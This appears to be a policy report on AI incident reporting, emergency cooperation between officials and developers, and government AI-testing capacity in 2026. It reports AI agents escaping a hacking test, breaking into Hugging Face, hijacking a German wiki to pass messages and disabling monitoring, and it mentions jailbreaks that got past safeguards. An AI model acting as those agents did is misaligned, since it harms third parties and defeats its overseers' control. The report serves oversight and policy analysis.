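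The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but much less for a model connected, even by accident, to other people's computers, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was for sale. A developer might also use a research model to produce training data for its commercial models. The METR investigation did not look into whether OpenAI would have done so.

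American states used older laws. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then sued on 16 November.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta can win on these claims without showing that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that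 every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published since the break-in.

These allegations are unproven, but OpenAI's own timeline supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable, at least from late June, when staff knew that agents in a hacking test were moving around the company's network.

### What officials may still not learn

Developers can report only the incidents they notice, and they decide how to classify them. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two frontier developers to have publicly disclosed such escapes. Their competitors may have had none, kept quiet about them, or not looked for them.

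The state laws' thresholds also leave gaps. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the laws might not cover an accident with one of them, however capable the model was.

OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU about another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki to pass messages. The Commission confirmed that it had the report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the "undue delay" standard.

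Government staff then have to understand the material. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight works only if the overseer can independently evaluate the system, and that disclosure helps less as models become more capable than the people checking them. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts contained only a million tokens (about 750,000 words), which is probably an underestimate, one person would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours to read them all. The AI Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Those 40 people would have to spend a full year on this one incident. The METR investigators avoided this by leaving most of the reading to error-prone AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. An office that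 lacks the staff or money for either method will end up relying on the company's summary.

Officials can also get basic facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had said it never intended to release the main model in the attack, and the reporting duty under the AI Act may depend on that point.

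### Objections from the industry

Companies object to the burden of reporting. A developer might run 50,000 agents in a week, and if 1% of them tried something they shouldn't, a duty to report every misbehaviour would produce 500 reports. Regulators would be overwhelmed and could easily miss the important one. This is a good objection to such a broad duty, but a law could instead cover any case in which a model gets unauthorised access to the internet or to somebody else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt. That law would have required OpenAI to report what its team saw in May. Such events should be rare, and officials need to know if they aren't.

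Large developers may also have to report the same accident to several governments whose definitions and deadlines differ. A common form would remove much of the extra work. California's emergency office can already accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, which would avoid some of the duplication.

The second complaint is that disclosure exposes trade secrets. When California required developers to disclose information about their training data, Elon Musk's xAI sued, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). But that law requires publication, whereas incident reports go to a government office, and California exempts them from public records requests. An office could still leak the reports or lose them to hackers, so it should not collect more technical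 detail than it can use. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' full records after an incident. That would help other defenders but could also give attackers working methods. Giving the full records to investigators and a summary to the public would achieve most of the benefit with less risk.

The worry that honesty gets punished is harder to answer. In his lawsuit, Bonta cited OpenAI's own later disclosures about agents that had disabled monitoring. A company that had looked less carefully, or published less, would have given him less to quote. Aviation regulators generally waive the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. AI regulators could do the same for developers that report on time, while keeping the full fine for those that hide incidents and leaving victims free to sue. Requiring every large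 developer to report would also help the candid ones, because their competitors could no longer gain an advantage by staying silent.

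## Bringing company experts in during an emergency

Officials may receive an incident report days after the event, and may not have the staff to understand it. In an emergency they need people from the company, who can answer questions in minutes and change the model the same day. The fullest example so far is the 18 days after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government worked out how to bring back Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

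### How the two models came back

Tom Brown, Anthropic co-founder and chief compute officer, spoke several times with Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over the first weekend. Anthropic also sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning the solution. CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, so the engineers made more. One source said Brown could sit with government specialists and go line by line through how the models behave under stress.

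| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13–14 June | Brown talks to Lutnick and Cairncross |
| Later in June | CAISI and the NSA reject Anthropic's first changes, and its engineers revise them |
| 26 June | Commerce lets about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 27 June | Several agencies have approved Fable 5, but the Pentagon and the NSA have not |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
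| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, while Mythos 5 is back only for a set of US organisations |

The main technical result was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens what people ask the larger model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the method Amazon found. If 1% of attempts got through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and sends them to an older model.

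Anthropic also ran the comparison that officials had needed on 12 June, and reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the engineers spent two weeks blocking something that weaker models would do for anyone, unless the same method also gave access to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it did not, but the company was evaluating its own product.

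The talks worked mainly because Anthropic sent people who could change the safeguards, and the government had testers who could tell them when a change had failed. The two sides had also worked together before. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes earlier work in which government testers saw the classifiers' scores directly and the two sides were in daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because its best products were offline. A company whose model is still on sale may be slower to send engineers.

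Much of the rest was improvised. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Chris Fall of CAISI and Cairncross both held technical meetings in Washington, and that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. The Treasury's chief information officer and the White House science office also took part in the technical discussions. One participant thought the government had brought in far more agencies than a single technical problem needed.

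It was also unclear whose approval counted. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree after other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe. The Pentagon was then in court with Anthropic over the "supply chain risk" label. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had lost access to Mythos because of the order, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government therefore had conflicts of interest in this emergency, although people usually worry about the company's.

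Personalities mattered more than they should have. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced the friction. But a source told Axios that Amodei never stepped aside and that Brown was better placed to discuss the technical details. Either way, it helped that Anthropic had a second senior person officials were willing to talk to.

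The public has seen very little of the evidence. Officials did not explain why the first changes failed or what standard the later ones met. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but that is too vague for engineers to test a model against. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but weak against this one method. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results, though it was reportedly ordered in June to stop making evaluations public.

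The terms of the settlement are vague too. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm analysis, lists the three commitments in Lutnick's final letter: Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

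### Arrangements for the next emergency

Officials have several ways to get outside experts quickly. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | Speed | Legal basis | Access to secrets | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company delegation | Hours to days | The company's consent | Knows the company's secrets but few of the government's | Wants its product on sale |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Days, for members | Executive Order 14409 | Rules not public | Members may learn of rivals' flaws |
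| Temporary government appointment | Days to weeks | Federal employment law | Classified material, with clearance | Shares in an AI company, or a job at one |
| Secondment | Weeks | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Classified material, with clearance | Home institution may depend on AI funding |
| Detachment 201 | Days | Army Reserve commission | Classified material, with clearance | Civilian job at a technology company |
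| Voluntary agreement | Months to set up, then hours | Defense Production Act, Section 708 | Whatever members agree to share | Rivals could use it to collude |
| Executive reserve | Months to recruit, then days | Defense Production Act, Section 710 | Classified material, with clearance | Civilian job in the industry |

Only the company's own delegation can repair a closed model, but others can judge the repair, find out what attackers are doing or protect the victims. A plan therefore needs at least one arrangement besides the delegation.

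On 14 July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June. It brings together the Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon, open-source software groups and companies that run critical infrastructure. The White House said Gold Eagle was already taking in reports of software flaws and deciding which were most urgent. Anthropic has promised to take part and to give officials its reports on attackers before publishing them.

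The administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but does not order companies to make them. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, though the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. In an emergency, it would help repair the hospital software that an AI model had broken into, but it is not designed to explain why the model's safeguards failed.

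The government can temporarily appoint outside experts as "special government employees", who can work for up to 130 days in a year and often keep an outside job. Secondments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act last longer, but they are only for people from universities, state governments, federally funded laboratories and some non-profit organisations, so an agency could not use one to bring in an engineer from OpenAI.

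The US Army tried another approach in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. The Army expected about 120 hours a year from each, or 15 eight-hour days, which is fewer days than the Fable 5 talks lasted. Using reserve officers saves time in an emergency because they are already sworn in. But none of the four worked at Anthropic, so in June 2026 they could at best have helped the government judge what Anthropic's engineers were telling it. Senior executives may also be unable to answer detailed questions about a classifier that engineers several levels below them built.

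Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows competing companies to make a voluntary agreement to work together on a threat to national defence. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Government officials supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. These agreements are slow to set up. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held its public meeting on an agreement for medical supplies on 21 May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. The government would have to sign an agreement for AI before an emergency began.

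Section 710 of the Defense Production Act lets agencies train a reserve of executives from private industry to fill government posts in an emergency, but agencies have made little use of it in recent decades. Congress set most of the act, including section 710, to expire on 30 September 2025 unless renewed. Section 708, which covers voluntary agreements with companies, was exempt. Planners can therefore build on those agreements, but they would need a lawyer to confirm that the reserve still has legal authority before relying on it.

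In October, President Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (profiled in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA is not included. A single coordinator would be better than June's parallel meetings, but the FTC can also investigate AI companies for deceiving customers, so engineers may be guarded when one of its officials is in the room.

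### Clearances, conflicts, antitrust and liability

A background check for top-secret access usually takes months, but agencies can grant some people temporary access before it is finished. The executive order on classified information also lets an agency head disclose secrets to people without clearance when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. It is often simpler to leave out the classified details. An engineer can explain a jailbreak without knowing which foreign intelligence service used it, so NSA staff could give the engineer the prompts without saying where they came from.

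The company also has secrets to protect. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and Executive Order 14409 calls for protections covering confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property when developers share models. These rules give the company much less assurance when ten agencies send people to the meeting. A smaller group would protect the company better and probably finish sooner.

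Conflict-of-interest law is the biggest obstacle to appointing company experts. It is a crime for federal employees to take part in a government decision that affects their own finances or those of their employer. An agency can waive this rule if the interest is too small to affect the person's judgment, but no agency could reasonably waive it for an Anthropic engineer who owned shares in the company and was helping to decide whether Fable 5 should return. The best solution is to treat the developer's staff as witnesses and let people without a stake decide. The June talks roughly followed this approach, since Anthropic's engineers proposed fixes and government testers judged them.

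An expert from a rival company has the opposite interest, so the same limits should apply. Officials can ask a rival to run a test, but shouldn't let it help decide how long its competitor stays offline.

Officials who want several developers on one call need to consider antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, so comparing jailbreaks on a call is probably safe. Agreeing to delay their next models is much riskier, and companies would want the protection of a Section 708 agreement first. A government lawyer can help by chairing the call, keeping a record and stopping any talk of prices or release dates.

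Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. They propose scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. A shared scale would save time in an emergency because engineers and officials wouldn't first have to agree on what "serious" means. But the developers writing it would all benefit from low scores, so CAISI or AISI should test it on real jailbreaks before any government adopts it.

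Liability makes companies cautious about what they admit, because their disclosures can be used against them in court. OpenAI's disclosures about its agents, for example, later appeared in California's lawsuit against it. Oil spill law offers a sensible compromise, under which people who help clean up under the government's plan generally don't have to pay for damage caused by their honest mistakes, but the company responsible for the spill gets no such protection. A similar rule for AI would protect a rival company or a university that tested a model at the government's request and reached the wrong conclusion, while the developer would still have to compensate its victims.

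A 2015 law gave companies some protection for sharing information about cyber threats. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for only a few months at a time, so officials should also check that it is in force before they promise its protection.

### The company that measured its own oil spill

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and left a BP well leaking about 1,500 metres below the surface. The US government had no equipment that could close a well at that depth, so it needed BP's engineers, much as officials need a developer's engineers to repair a closed model. It also needed to know how much oil was leaking, but BP controlled the cameras filming the leak.

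| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| 24 April | 1,000 |
| 28 April | 5,000 |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000 |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 |
| 2 August | 62,000 at the start, falling to 53,000 |

The last estimate was 62 times the first and 12 times the second. The second was a government scientist's rough calculation, but it remained the official figure for four weeks.

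BP had a financial reason to prefer a low estimate of the flow, because US law bases the fine for a spill partly on the number of barrels spilled. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow. It also paid $525 million to settle claims by the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors.

Outside scientists got the data in stages. On 12 May, under pressure from journalists and politicians, BP released a 30-second video of the leak. Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, used software to track how fast shapes in the plume moved between frames. He told National Public Radio that the flow was about 70,000 barrels a day, give or take 20%. His estimate was much closer to the actual flow than the official figure was after three weeks. A week later, BP began to provide a live feed after members of Congress demanded one.

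On 19 May the government set up its own Flow Rate Technical Group under Marcia McNutt, the director of the US Geological Survey. Its members came from federal agencies, national laboratories and universities. Their first estimate, a week later, was still far too low because they had begun with poor video and some of their figures were minimums. Even independent experts can be wrong if the company chooses which evidence they see.

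The later estimates improved because the scientists began to take their own measurements. On 31 May a team from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution used sound waves from an underwater vehicle to measure the plume's speed and shape, and estimated the flow at close to 60,000 barrels a day. In July, when BP closed the well with a new cap, scientists from the national laboratories used pressure readings from the cap to calculate the flow just before it stopped, then worked backwards to estimate the flow since the start of the spill.

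The government's final estimate in 2010, 4.9 million barrels, may have been somewhat high. A federal judge decided in 2015 that 4.0 million barrels had left the well. But even that lower total averages about 46,000 barrels a day over 87 days, nine times the estimate officials used for most of the first month.

The mistake probably affected the response to the spill as well as the fine. In late May BP tried to stop the leak by pumping heavy mud into the well, an operation it called "top kill", but gave up after three days when it failed. The Justice Department later said that BP engineers had concluded beforehand that the operation was unlikely to work if the flow was above 15,000 barrels a day. Officials who believed the figure of 5,000 had no reason to doubt the plan.

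An AI developer controls its usage logs, as BP controlled its video of the leak. Officials should ask for all the logs early and find at least one measurement that doesn't depend on the developer, such as network records from the victims or a test on the government's own computers. They should also show the raw data to someone outside the response, who might notice, as Wereley did, that the official number can't be right.

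### When the company is in China

The US government could not fly engineers from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, to Washington in an emergency. If attackers used a Chinese model against American hospitals, US officials would need the Chinese government's help to reach its developer quickly. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents.

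Officials could use such a channel to ask whether an attack was deliberate, request that a developer suspend certain accounts, or warn that an American agent had escaped and might reach Chinese networks. Such warnings may be the most valuable use. After Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI took four days to work out that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might have spent those four days thinking that the United States had carried out the attack.

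The channel's obvious weakness is that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. Either side may also lie, or keep quiet because admitting an accident would reveal what its models can do. Officials should grade what they hear like any other secondhand report. They can make an honest answer more likely by agreeing beforehand on a short form with fields for the time, the affected systems and a technical contact, but not for who is to blame.

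An emergency channel to a company's experts would be less useful if attackers were running the company's open-weight model on their own machines, because the company could not suspend their access. Its engineers could still explain how they had trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

### What people have rehearsed

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined American preparations two years before the Fable 5 shutdown. It considered three emergencies: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. These scenarios have held up well, since OpenAI's agents later did a mild version of the first and Amazon's report raised the third, though for hacking instead of biology. The paper's description of the government is mostly out of date, because the US AI Safety Institute became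 CAISI in 2025 and Executive Order 14409 has added new procedures.

CISA ran two exercises in 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry attended the first in June, and about 150 people attended the second in September. CISA used the results to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about AI security incidents. This experience seems to make CISA an obvious member of the Super Intelligence Force.

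Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for a public and political revolt against the industry after a catastrophe. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet or even power and water, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026). The executives' concern about such an attack is useful, but practising how to answer angry politicians does not necessarily prepare a company to find the right logs during an emergency. Governments should invite the engineers who would do that work to a joint exercise in which some data is missing and the first report is wrong.

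### A call-out plan

Suppose that a US hospital reports on a Saturday morning that attackers have broken into its booking system. Its security contractor has found signs that they used a closed American model and got round its safeguards. The official in charge could work from a list like this one:

| When | Whom to call | Deputy | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The contractor who saw the evidence | The hospital's head of security | What did you see yourself, and can you send the records? |
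| First hour | The developer's on-call safeguards engineer | Its head of security | Can you save the logs, find the accounts and suspend them? |
| First hour | CISA's duty officer | An FBI cyber agent | Can you warn other hospitals and trace the attackers? |
| First hour | The official who can order a restriction | A stand-in with the same powers | What is the smallest measure that would stop this? |
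| First day | CAISI's lead hacking tester | A counterpart at the NSA | Can you reproduce the bypass? |
| First day | A rival developer's testing team | A second rival's team | Can your own models do the same thing? |
| First day | An independent evaluator such as METR | A university researcher | Do the raw logs support the developer's account? |
| First day | A government lawyer | An ethics officer | Who may see what, and who must stay out of the decision? |
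| First week | The engineer who can change the safeguards | A colleague who helped build them | Can you fix this alongside our testers? |
| First week | AISI in Britain | Another allied testing institute | Can you break the fix without seeing our method? |
| First week | A reviewer who took no part in the first decision | A second reviewer | Should the restriction continue? |

The FBI might want to leave the attackers' accounts open so it can watch them, while the hospital wants them closed. With patients at risk, the official should probably ask the developer to suspend the accounts as soon as it has saved the logs. Anthropic has said it is creating a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock, which should make the company easier to reach. Officials need an equivalent phone number for every other major developer.

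The rival should receive the prompts and a copy of the hospital software, but not the developer's logs or the design of its filters. It should return its models' full outputs. A rival may want to make its competitor look careless, or to play the problem down if its own model has the same weakness. The evaluator has no product to defend and should see the complete logs, including those from before the attack. OpenAI kept its own handling of the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of METR's investigation, so the agreement with each developer should state from the start that the developer's own handling of an incident is in scope.

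Suppose the developer says that one account carried out the attack, but the evaluator finds 12 accounts using the same prompt. The official should show both of them the disputed records and ask CISA whether activity from the other 11 accounts matches attacks on other hospitals. Until someone can explain the difference, the official should assume that the attack is still going on.

Deputies make it much more likely that every role is covered. If each of the four people in the first hour has an 80% chance of answering on a Saturday, the chance of reaching all four is only 41% (0.8⁴). If each has a deputy who is equally likely to answer, the chance of reaching at least one of the two is 96%, and the chance of covering all four roles is 85% (0.96⁴). This assumes that absences are unrelated, so a deputy who is at the same conference as the main contact is not much use.

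The government's technical specialists already know many of the experts it would need in an emergency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group of specialists from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies. Its members could suggest whom to call in a biological or nuclear emergency, where hacking experts would lack the necessary knowledge.

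Lists of experts to call in an emergency go out of date quickly. CAISI's director left in July, a month after the Fable 5 talks, and Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave while the talks were still going on. Someone should call every number on the list four times a year, without warning and sometimes at night, and replace anyone who doesn't answer. Confidentiality agreements, clearances and conflict-of-interest checks should be finished before a name goes on the list.

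A government outside the United States would also need the phone number of a named counterpart in Washington. In Britain, AISI would lead the testing, but the White House showed in September that it could ask American developers to keep new models from AISI. A British official should therefore call that counterpart within the first hour, before asking the developer for anything it might think it needs permission to provide.

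## Keeping enough expertise inside government

An official with a good emergency contact list can reach a developer's engineers within the hour, but someone in government still has to know what to ask them. In June, CAISI and the NSA could reject Anthropic's first repair to Fable 5 because they had their own testers. Governments need such experts even when a company cooperates. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR's investigators a fuller set of transcripts only once the investigators had pointed out gaps in the first. A less skilled team might have missed the gaps and based its report on the incomplete set.

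### Talking about the work and doing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with interactional expertise can talk competently with the specialists in a field, while people with contributory expertise can do the specialists' work. Collins tested his own interactional expertise in 2006, after studying gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their physics. He answered written questions about the field, and nine researchers compared his answers with a physicist's. Seven couldn't tell which were which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

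Officials can evidently learn to question engineers without becoming engineers themselves, which is encouraging. But it also means a minister can't tell from a good briefing whether the adviser who gave it could rerun the test.

Rost argues that AI oversight now relies on interactional expertise, which starts to become insufficient as the systems become more capable. *The New York Times*' "Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI" (2026) describes a case where talking to the developer would not have been enough. Four experts at AISI asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of equipment and step-by-step instructions. An official who had only discussed the safeguards with the developer might have learned only that the model refuses such requests.

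Even AISI has only part of the expertise it needs. Its researchers can do what an attacker would do, but developers don't tell them how they train their best models.

No government can employ a specialist in everything, so officials also have to choose which outside experts to believe. Rost cites four tests proposed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman: how well experts defend their views against rivals, whether other experts agree with them, how often they have been right, and whether they have a conflict of interest. These tests are useful, but applying them takes some knowledge. For example, more than 125 security experts supported Anthropic in June, but to judge how much weight their agreement deserves, officials would need to know how many of them had read Amazon's paper.

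Rost doubts that the tests would work if the "expert" were an AI system more capable than its overseers, because it would have no peers to be compared with. This is a reason to be cautious about filling staffing gaps with AI agents.

### The American and British institutes

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives the budget of CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, as $10 million a year. It says this is about one-eighth of AISI's, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. The New York Times gives AISI's funding as £360 million (about $480 million), but this probably covers several years, so comparing it with CAISSI's yearly budget would overstate the gap about sixfold.

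Counts of AISI's staff also differ. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May. The AI Security Institute's June job advertisement, *Director AISI*, gives a total of about 200, including over 100 in technical jobs. The newspaper may therefore have counted only the technical staff.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | About 200, over 100 of them technical |
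| Yearly budget | $10 million | Roughly $80 million |
| Pay | Ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), with more for senior leaders |
| Leadership | Acting director since July | Director and chief research officer, as equals |
| Publication | Reportedly ordered in June to stop its capability reports | Publishes research but keeps a lot of it private |

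Funding for posts is a better explanation for the difference in size than the top rates of pay, which are too close to account for it. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. METR's inquiry at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing, which would take 4% of that budget.

The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because the NSA and other agencies have their own specialists and budgets. But AISI can also call on Britain's intelligence services.

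Britain got a clear return on its spending in April, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It can't require developers to provide models, so it needs enough expertise to make them want its opinion. That expertise did not stop the White House from asking the developers in September to delay its access to models.

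AISI's position within the UK isn't secure either. Ministers created it without legislation, and Rost notes that they changed its remit twice in 15 months. They have since abolished the department that founded it, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nobody has to tell Parliament if a developer refuses to give AISI access.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

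CAISI lost two directors in four months. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who resigned in July. Commerce told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. In November the center still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman was doing the job while also running NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

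Even a competent temporary head will find it harder to refuse a request from the White House or to promise recruits that the work will continue. AISI, by contrast, expects its director to stay for at least three years.

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The Journal linked the order to growing concerns about national security. Gizmodo named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind it.

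Attackers can learn from a detailed public report which model is best at which kind of attack, and the report may reveal how the government tests. But without any reports, the public has to rely on developers' own figures, and outside experts can't point out the government's mistakes. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd also argued for publishing because CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and where their security was weak. He asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing.

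CAISI still published two more evaluations in July, both of Chinese models, perhaps because the order covered only American models or because officials made exceptions. By November, according to the Associated Press, the centre had stopped publishing its research. AISI's practice of releasing some results and sharing the sensitive ones privately seems better than publishing everything or nothing, since officials can report a score without revealing a working attack.

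By October the centre also had its third name since 2023, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. A change in who supervised the staff was probably more important. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

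A White House official said that there had been coordination problems with Commerce, and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions about AI were made. This is plausible, since several agencies held parallel meetings during the talks over Fable 5. The White House also left CAISI off its list of participants when it announced the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in July, according to a CNBC report cited in 张's *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

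Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Officials could also push for findings that hurt a company in dispute with the administration. Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a result. But Cairncross's office took part in the request to hold back GPT-5.6, and it asked developers to keep new models from AISI. If the testers also answer to him, the same office can propose a restriction, supervise the tests meant to justify it, and decide whether anyone sees the results.

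According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that office declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit.

The White House could keep most of the benefits of closer contact and still protect the testers from political pressure. US intelligence analysts already work under a rule that their assessments must be independent of political considerations. CAISI's staff could follow the same rule, sign and date their findings before officials decide what to do, and send a copy to the congressional committees that oversee the agency.

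### Adding capacity from outside

Borrowing from a larger programme may be the quickest way to add technical staff. The Office of Personnel Management launched US Tech Force in December 2025, with plans to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies. The jobs would last two years and, unlike the emergency appointments, are full-time. Most recruits would be early in their careers and earn roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI signed up as partners and could send experienced managers and consider hiring recruits afterwards.

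The programme helps CAISSI find people, but the agencies have to pay their salaries. Twenty recruits at $250,000 each, including overheads, would take half of CAISSI's budget. Because terms last two years, an agency that hires steadily would replace half the group each year if everyone left on time, and the average member would have only one year's experience in the job. Recruits may also be reluctant to criticise a company they hope to join. Their supervisors can check for this by having someone else repeat an important test, but only if the agency has enough permanent experts.

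A second proposal would use research centres that the government already funds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The article recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres do long-term work for government agencies and include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They would evaluate the standards, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

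The federation's strongest argument is that the centres don't depend financially on the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements restrict outside work. The federation compares its plan to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check the services and agencies decide whether to approve them. But in FedRAMP the cloud company normally hires and pays its assessor. The federation's plan improves on this by having the government pay.

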